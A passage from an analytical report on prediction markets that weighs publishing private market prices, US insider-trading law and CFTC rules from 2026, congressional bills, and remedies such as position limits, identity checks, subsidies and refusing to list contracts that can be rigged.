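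A sponsor also has to want the forecasts. Glimt, a prediction poll run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency with Ukraine's government, sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence. Servan-Schreiber calls it the first case of a state using a public crowd's forecasts in its wartime decisions. He gives no figures for its accuracy, but it had a committed user from the start, which the American market never had.

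### Can the sponsor publish the price?

The main drawback of a private market is that the public can't see the price. Nora's employer learns that the product will be late, but its customers don't. Strumpf sees this as part of the attraction, since a company will pay for information that its competitors can't see.

Publishing a private market's prices would bring back some of the problems of public exchanges. Suppose trading by a drug company's staff lowers the estimated chance that a trial will succeed from 70% to 30%. If investors can see that estimate, it can move the share price, so an employee who owns shares has a reason to push the estimate back up, and she risks only points. The researchers' price pushes had a lasting effect on Manifold's play-money markets, which suggests that markets can be manipulated even without real money. This conflicts with Servan-Schreiber's description of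 well-designed markets and polls with almost no money involved as immune to manipulation and fraud.

Keeping the price secret is also risky, because everyone who can see the 30% figure knows something that investors don't, and some of them may bet on it elsewhere. Public exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list contracts on many companies, so a private market could give hundreds more people inside information to trade on. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (March 2026) reported that few of the more than 100 businesses it contacted, including banks and law firms, had explicit rules about such bets. Some have since written them. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, the disk-drive maker Seagate bans staff from speculating on the company on these exchanges, while OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair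 advantage.

Strumpf notes that publishing would help with the securities-law problem, because staff are no longer insiders once everyone has the information. But publishing might destroy most of the value the company was paying for.

Publishing forecasts is much easier when a market's members can neither control the event nor know the answer in advance, as with the spread of a disease. Another example is Hypermind's market on politics and world affairs, which uses play money and pays $5,000 a year in prizes. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports that in 1,141 markets over 12 years its probabilities were within one percentage point of the observed frequencies on average. That is good calibration, but the analysis is the company's own, and Polymarket and Kalshi mostly list different questions. Manipulators may also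 have ignored Hypermind because few newspapers quote it.

It is therefore safest to publish forecasts on the questions where members have the fewest secrets to contribute. On other questions, the public would also have to trust the sponsor to publish bad news, and the managers who closed four markets after unwelcome forecasts probably would not have published it. A sponsor could commit in advance to releasing every price a year after each question closes. Customers waiting for Nora's product would get no warning, but outsiders could check whether the company's forecasts were accurate and whether its executives had ignored them.

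## Proposed rules and designs for public markets

A company that runs a private market can choose its traders and discipline the ones who cheat. A public exchange takes bets from strangers, so it depends on its own rulebook and on federal law. Most US law on insider trading developed around company shares, and much of it doesn't fit event contracts.

### What the law forbids

US courts recognise two kinds of illegal insider trading in shares. Under the classical theory, a company's managers cheat the shareholders they trade with if they don't first disclose what they know, because they owe those shareholders loyalty. Under the misappropriation theory, a trader cheats the person who trusted him with the information. For example, a lawyer advising on a takeover cheats his client by secretly buying shares in the target.

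The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the classical theory of insider trading is unlikely to apply to event contracts, because their buyers and sellers usually owe each other no loyalty. Mitts and Ofir add that most contracts on politics or the economy probably aren't securities, so the securities fraud rules don't cover them.

The CFTC's Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011 and modelled on the main securities fraud rule, fills part of the gap. It forbids deception in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps, and many event contracts are probably swaps. An engineer who uses his employer's secret data to bet breaks the rule because he deceives his employer. But the rule doesn't require traders to have the same information, and the CFTC has said they may use nonpublic information they obtained lawfully.

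Macey and Enriques defend this approach by arguing that one side of nearly every trade knows more than the other, so a rule requiring equal knowledge would punish careful research along with theft. A printer had worked out the targets of planned takeovers from documents at his workplace and bought their shares. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that he had broken no duty to the sellers, who were strangers to him. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Court accepted in 1997, he could still have been liable for betraying the people who supplied the documents.

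Rule 180.1 would probably treat some typical traders like this:

| Trader | Source of the advantage | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorologist with a better storm model | Her own work | Legal |
| A fan who times anthem rehearsals from outside the stadium | His own observation | Legal |
| An engineer who bets on his employer's secret list | His employer's trust | Illegal |
| A friend who hears early about a celebrity's engagement | A private conversation | Depends on whether anyone broke a promise of secrecy |
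| A candidate who bets that she will withdraw | Her own plans | Unclear |

The candidate is a hard case because her plans belong to her, so she hasn't misappropriated anything. In February 2026 the CFTC said that a candidate who had traded on his own race had "potentially" broken the rule, but it didn't fully explain how. A case it settled in July was clearer because it involved deception. George Santos, a former congressman, had bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and, to move the price, had posted misleading statements about his plans. He gave up about $17,570, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. A candidate who bets silently would be harder to charge.

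Prosecutors can also use the general wire fraud law, but two appeals court rulings limit it. One held that information about a federal agency's upcoming decisions isn't government "property", and the other held that a company's secret counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. The second ruling could matter for Google's list of top searches, which had little commercial value as a secret. Nobody knows yet whether courts will apply the same limits to Rule 180.1. Federal officials face a separate ban on using information from their jobs to trade futures and swaps.

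### What exchanges and regulators changed in 2026

In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket changed their rulebooks to bar candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues, and employees on contracts tied to their employers. Kalshi's rules go further than the law. They exclude anyone with access to important nonpublic information about a contract's subject, whether or not that person has a duty to keep it secret, and anyone with any influence on the outcome, however small. Read literally, they could bar a forecaster who had paid for a private poll, as well as every voter in an election. Kalshi is unlikely to enforce them that way, but Fay can't be sure her research won't get her suspended.

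Exchanges can list a contract without CFTC approval if they certify that it is legal. The agency can then block contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), proposed in June, sets out how the agency would use this power. The agency approved a final version on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), but the agency's announcement didn't describe the provisions.

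The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the June version. The CFTC would judge contracts one by one and count four things against them: a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement terms, a particular risk of leaks or insider trading, and demands that the exchange's own compliance systems would struggle to meet. It would very likely block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. It would generally accept contracts on who wins a game, but probably block those on injuries, referees' decisions, single plays and games below college level.

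This would stop some of the easiest bets to rig. But a contract on which words an executive will say doesn't involve war, crime or gaming, so the public-interest test wouldn't cover it. The CFTC would have to rely on a separate requirement that exchanges list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation.

Blocking war contracts would be a greater loss to people who read the forecasts. Schwarz found the clearest demand for forecasts of wars and other risks. A US ban would remove war forecasts from the exchanges that the CFTC supervises, though Polymarket's offshore site could keep listing the contracts.

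In October the CFTC also proposed to include event contracts in the definition of a swap (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the agency wants to confirm that it alone, and not the states, regulates these contracts. The definition also affects insider trading, because Rule 180.1 covers swaps. By April 2026, two federal district courts had ruled that sports contracts were swaps, and two had ruled that they weren't.

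### Bills in Congress

Most of the bills target either officials who trade or the contracts they might be tempted to trade. In April 2026 the Senate, acting on its own, banned senators and their staff from trading event contracts. The best-known bill, H.R. 7004, would bar federal elected officials, political appointees, congressional staff and executive agency employees from trading contracts on government policy, government action or political outcomes if they had relevant inside information or could reasonably get it through their work.

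Mitts and Ofir doubt that H.R. 7004 would have stopped the cases they studied, because other laws already covered military staff with secret plans, one suspect was an Israeli reservist, and other suspicious bets concerned a company's product launch and Taylor Swift's engagement. The bill's main advantage is that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an official traded on secret information. However, market prices would no longer reflect the honest opinions of officials who understand policy well.

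*Legislation Can Stop Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that the ban should cover everyone in public office, because the Senate's rule doesn't extend to the executive and judicial branches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026), the House had passed a defence bill by mid-August that would restrict trading by soldiers and civilian defence staff. An intelligence bill would bar people with security clearances from trading on subjects they have secret information about until two years after they leave the job.

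The BETS OFF Act goes much further. Outside finance, commerce and economics, it would ban bets on government actions, on outcomes that one person completely controls, and on outcomes that anybody knows in advance. It might also apply to Americans who bet offshore. It would have covered the bets on Maduro and the Nobel prize, but it would also end betting on most of the diplomatic and military questions that readers want answered.

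### Regulating platforms, contracts and traders

Mitts and Ofir set out three possible reforms. The broadest would require any operator that offers event contracts to Americans, wherever it is based, to register, watch for suspicious trades and report them. Regulators could then punish fraud without having to guess in advance which contracts will attract insiders. Forecasters and uninformed traders would gain if insiders had fewer places to trade.

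These rules are limited because US regulators can supervise only platforms that cooperate or that they can reach abroad. After Van Dyke failed to open an account at a regulated exchange, he allegedly went to Polymarket's offshore site. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could refuse registration to companies whose offshore exchanges are easy for Americans to use, or restrict payments to those exchanges. Refusing registration would put pressure on Polymarket, which runs both a regulated exchange and an offshore one.

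Their second reform would add special rules for contracts on government data, military and diplomatic operations, and major company news. The effect on forecasts depends on the rules. Barring the few officials who see an inflation figure early would barely reduce the price's accuracy, but removing the contract would take away Kalshi's inflation forecasts, which are at least as good as economists'. Mitts and Ofir concede that insiders would switch to contracts that the rules left out. For example, a soldier who couldn't bet on a raid could bet on whether the president it was meant to remove would lose office.

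The third reform would clarify that Rule 180.1 covers the duties of secrecy that soldiers, officials and employees owe to their employers. The clarification would apply directly to traders, even on unsupervised platforms. The reform would have little effect on prices if only a few insiders have been trading, and it would leave Fay's research legal.

### Refusing to list contracts that someone can rig

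Macey and Enriques also want to punish people who betray a confidence, but they would leave that mostly to employers, governments and existing law. They oppose blocking a contract solely because of the risk of insider trading. They see the victim as the person whose secret was betrayed, not the trader on the other side of the bet.

Under their stricter rule, just as the law bars people from insuring a stranger's life, they would presume against listing contracts whose outcome a trader could decide. These include contracts on a referee's next call, the words a chief executive will say, whether a named official will resign, and whether a website will go down. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as independent verification, or by showing that businesses need the contract to hedge.

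Punishing manipulation after the event works badly for such bets because the tampering looks normal. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. Pitchers miss the strike zone all the time, so a deliberate miss doesn't stand out. Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, whose work Macey and Enriques cite, would instead keep such contracts and prosecute manipulation aggressively.

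Refusing to list these contracts would hurt manipulators most. Readers would lose little, since hardly anyone needs a forecast of the next pitch, and uninformed traders would lose some entertainment. A refusal is harder to justify for serious questions, because many important decisions also depend on one person or a small group. Schwarz thinks tariff contracts produced useful information, yet President Trump could change tariffs from month to month. Macey and Enriques would allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rates because they are useful for hedging, and tariff contracts might qualify for the same reason.

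Macey and Enriques discuss a market on Middle East politics that the Pentagon's research agency funded in 2003. The government cancelled it within days of the first press reports, after critics warned that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. Macey and Enriques would still ban a contract on a biological attack on Israel, but they see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. The contract that Van Dyke allegedly bought was almost the same, but about Venezuela. Their rule would probably have allowed it and left the Army to deal with him.

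The proposal's success also depends on who applies it. Exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026 alone, and by August the CFTC's current leadership had not used its public-interest power to review any. In Front Office Sports (2026), CFTC chairman Michael Selig calls the exchanges "the first line of defense". The exchanges want customers to trust them, but they also earn fees on the contracts they would have to refuse.

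### Identity checks and position limits

The CFTC approved new reporting rules for event contracts on November 23, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

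Knowing traders' names makes it easier to find an insider who splits a bet among several accounts, or a manipulator who poses as a crowd, which helps both skilled forecasters and uninformed traders. But the price may lose information from people who would trade only anonymously, including some with lawful reasons for privacy. Outsiders are also less able to spot suspicious trades on a regulated exchange that keeps its accounts private. Strangers spotted AlphaRaccoon's winning bets because Polymarket's records are public.

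A position limit caps how much one person can stake. With a cap of $1,000 per contract, Van Dyke could have bought about 13,500 shares at 7.4 cents and made about $12,500, instead of more than $404,000. Under the same cap, a manipulator couldn't have spent $375,000 in one evening to hold up Romney's price.

Under the same cap, Fay could buy only 2,000 contracts at 50 cents, so $300 of research would pay for itself only if she expected to find an error of at least 15 cents, compared with 6 cents if she could buy 5,000. The cap would also limit how much she could correct a price that many small traders had got wrong. The Iowa exchange worked with a $500 limit, but its market was on a presidential election, where traders had free polls. Limits seem better suited to questions that a few people control or know the answer to, where forecasters are already at a disadvantage.

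Limits also need identity checks, because a trader can get around a cap by opening more accounts. Théo used four.

### Paying for useful questions

Fay makes her money on the big exchanges from uninformed traders, so she researches what they like to bet on. Hanania suggests heavily subsidised real-money questions on serious subjects instead.

By a rough calculation, sponsors might lose up to about $70 million if they used Hanson's scoring rule to fund all 6,797 of the questions that Schwarz considered useful. This assumes that each question starts at 50% and that *b* is about $15,000, the value at which Fay would earn about $300 on average by correctly moving a probability to 60%. The sponsors could then lose at most about $10,400 a question. Kalshi's fees on its record Saturday were about a quarter of the $70 million total.

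Forecasters and readers would gain most from subsidies, at no cost to uninformed traders. Subsidies should also weaken manipulators by increasing the reward for correcting a false price. But an insider who trades first would take most of the subsidy, so sponsors would get more research for their money on questions nobody can answer yet, such as how a disease will spread.

Exchanges can reduce insiders' advantage by writing better questions. A week before the US strike on Iran, a contract with a deadline of February 28 cost 20 cents, and one with a deadline of December 31 cost 75. Someone who knew about the strike could make a profit of four times the stake on the first contract but only a third of the stake on the second. If an exchange listed only the longer deadline, inside information would be less valuable, and the price would still show whether traders expected a strike that year. Readers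 would lose the information about timing, and gamblers would find the bet less exciting.

Exchanges can protect the result from manipulation by naming several independent sources, or by averaging prices as Polymarket now does for Bitcoin. This does not hurt forecasters unless the sources often disagree and settlement becomes harder to predict.

### Prestige for good forecasters

Hanania thinks money alone won't attract intellectuals, and wants to combine it with prestige. He suggests that Polymarket could have worked with a serious news organisation, or funded a university centre under Robin Hanson or the psychologist Philip Tetlock to test which ideologies predict events best. He thinks this is worth trying but doesn't promise that it would work. He also suspects that the best forecasters are already running successful hedge funds.

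Public recognition would mostly help skilled forecasters and readers who want to know whom to trust. It is less useful to insiders, because a perfect record they can't explain invites an investigation. Ranking people by profit would be a poor way to award recognition, because profits also reflect luck and inside information. A score for stated probabilities would be a better basis, since forecasters' rankings in the Good Judgment Project were more stable from year to year in polls, where they stated probabilities, than in markets. Contests that honour only the top few also encourage exaggerated forecasts, because a bold forecast that comes true can lift someone past more careful rivals.

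The likely effects on each group differ considerably:

| Remedy | Skilled forecasters | Insiders | Manipulators | Uninformed traders | Readers of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing betrayed confidences | Gain | Lose | Little change | Gain | Mixed |
| Refusing contracts that someone can rig | Gain a little | Lose a little | Lose | Mixed | Little change |
| Identity checks | Gain | Lose | Lose | Gain | Mixed |
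| Position limits | Lose | Lose | Lose | Gain | Mixed |
| Sponsor subsidies | Gain | Gain | Lose | Little change | Gain |
| Longer deadlines and several sources | Gain | Lose | Lose | Mixed | Mixed |
| Prestige | Gain | Little change | Little change | Little change | Gain |

### What a ban on insiders would cost the forecast

The hardest conflict is that banning insiders to protect forecasters can also remove the most informative trades. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, when 10% of Fay's customers are insiders, her five-point edge earns her almost nothing. If a ban cut that share to 5%, she would earn about 1.3 cents from each customer who came to her, but the price would need about four times as many trades to reflect what the remaining insiders knew.

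Whether the public gains from a ban depends on how much Fay and her rivals can find out for themselves. If Fishman and Hagerty's model carries over to event contracts, a ban might slightly improve forecasts on questions that many analysts can research, such as whether a bill will pass, but badly damage forecasts of a committee's secret choice.

Rule 180.1 depends on whether the trader betrayed somebody, so it applies equally to leaked information that no analyst could have worked out and to information that many could have. Macey and Enriques accept the resulting loss of accuracy to protect the person whose secret it was. In the Nobel prize case, the loss would have been about ten hours' notice of the announcement.

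Keeping a military raid secret matters far more than forecasting it. Readers would have lost almost no information if Van Dyke's alleged bets had been blocked, because the bets barely moved the price.
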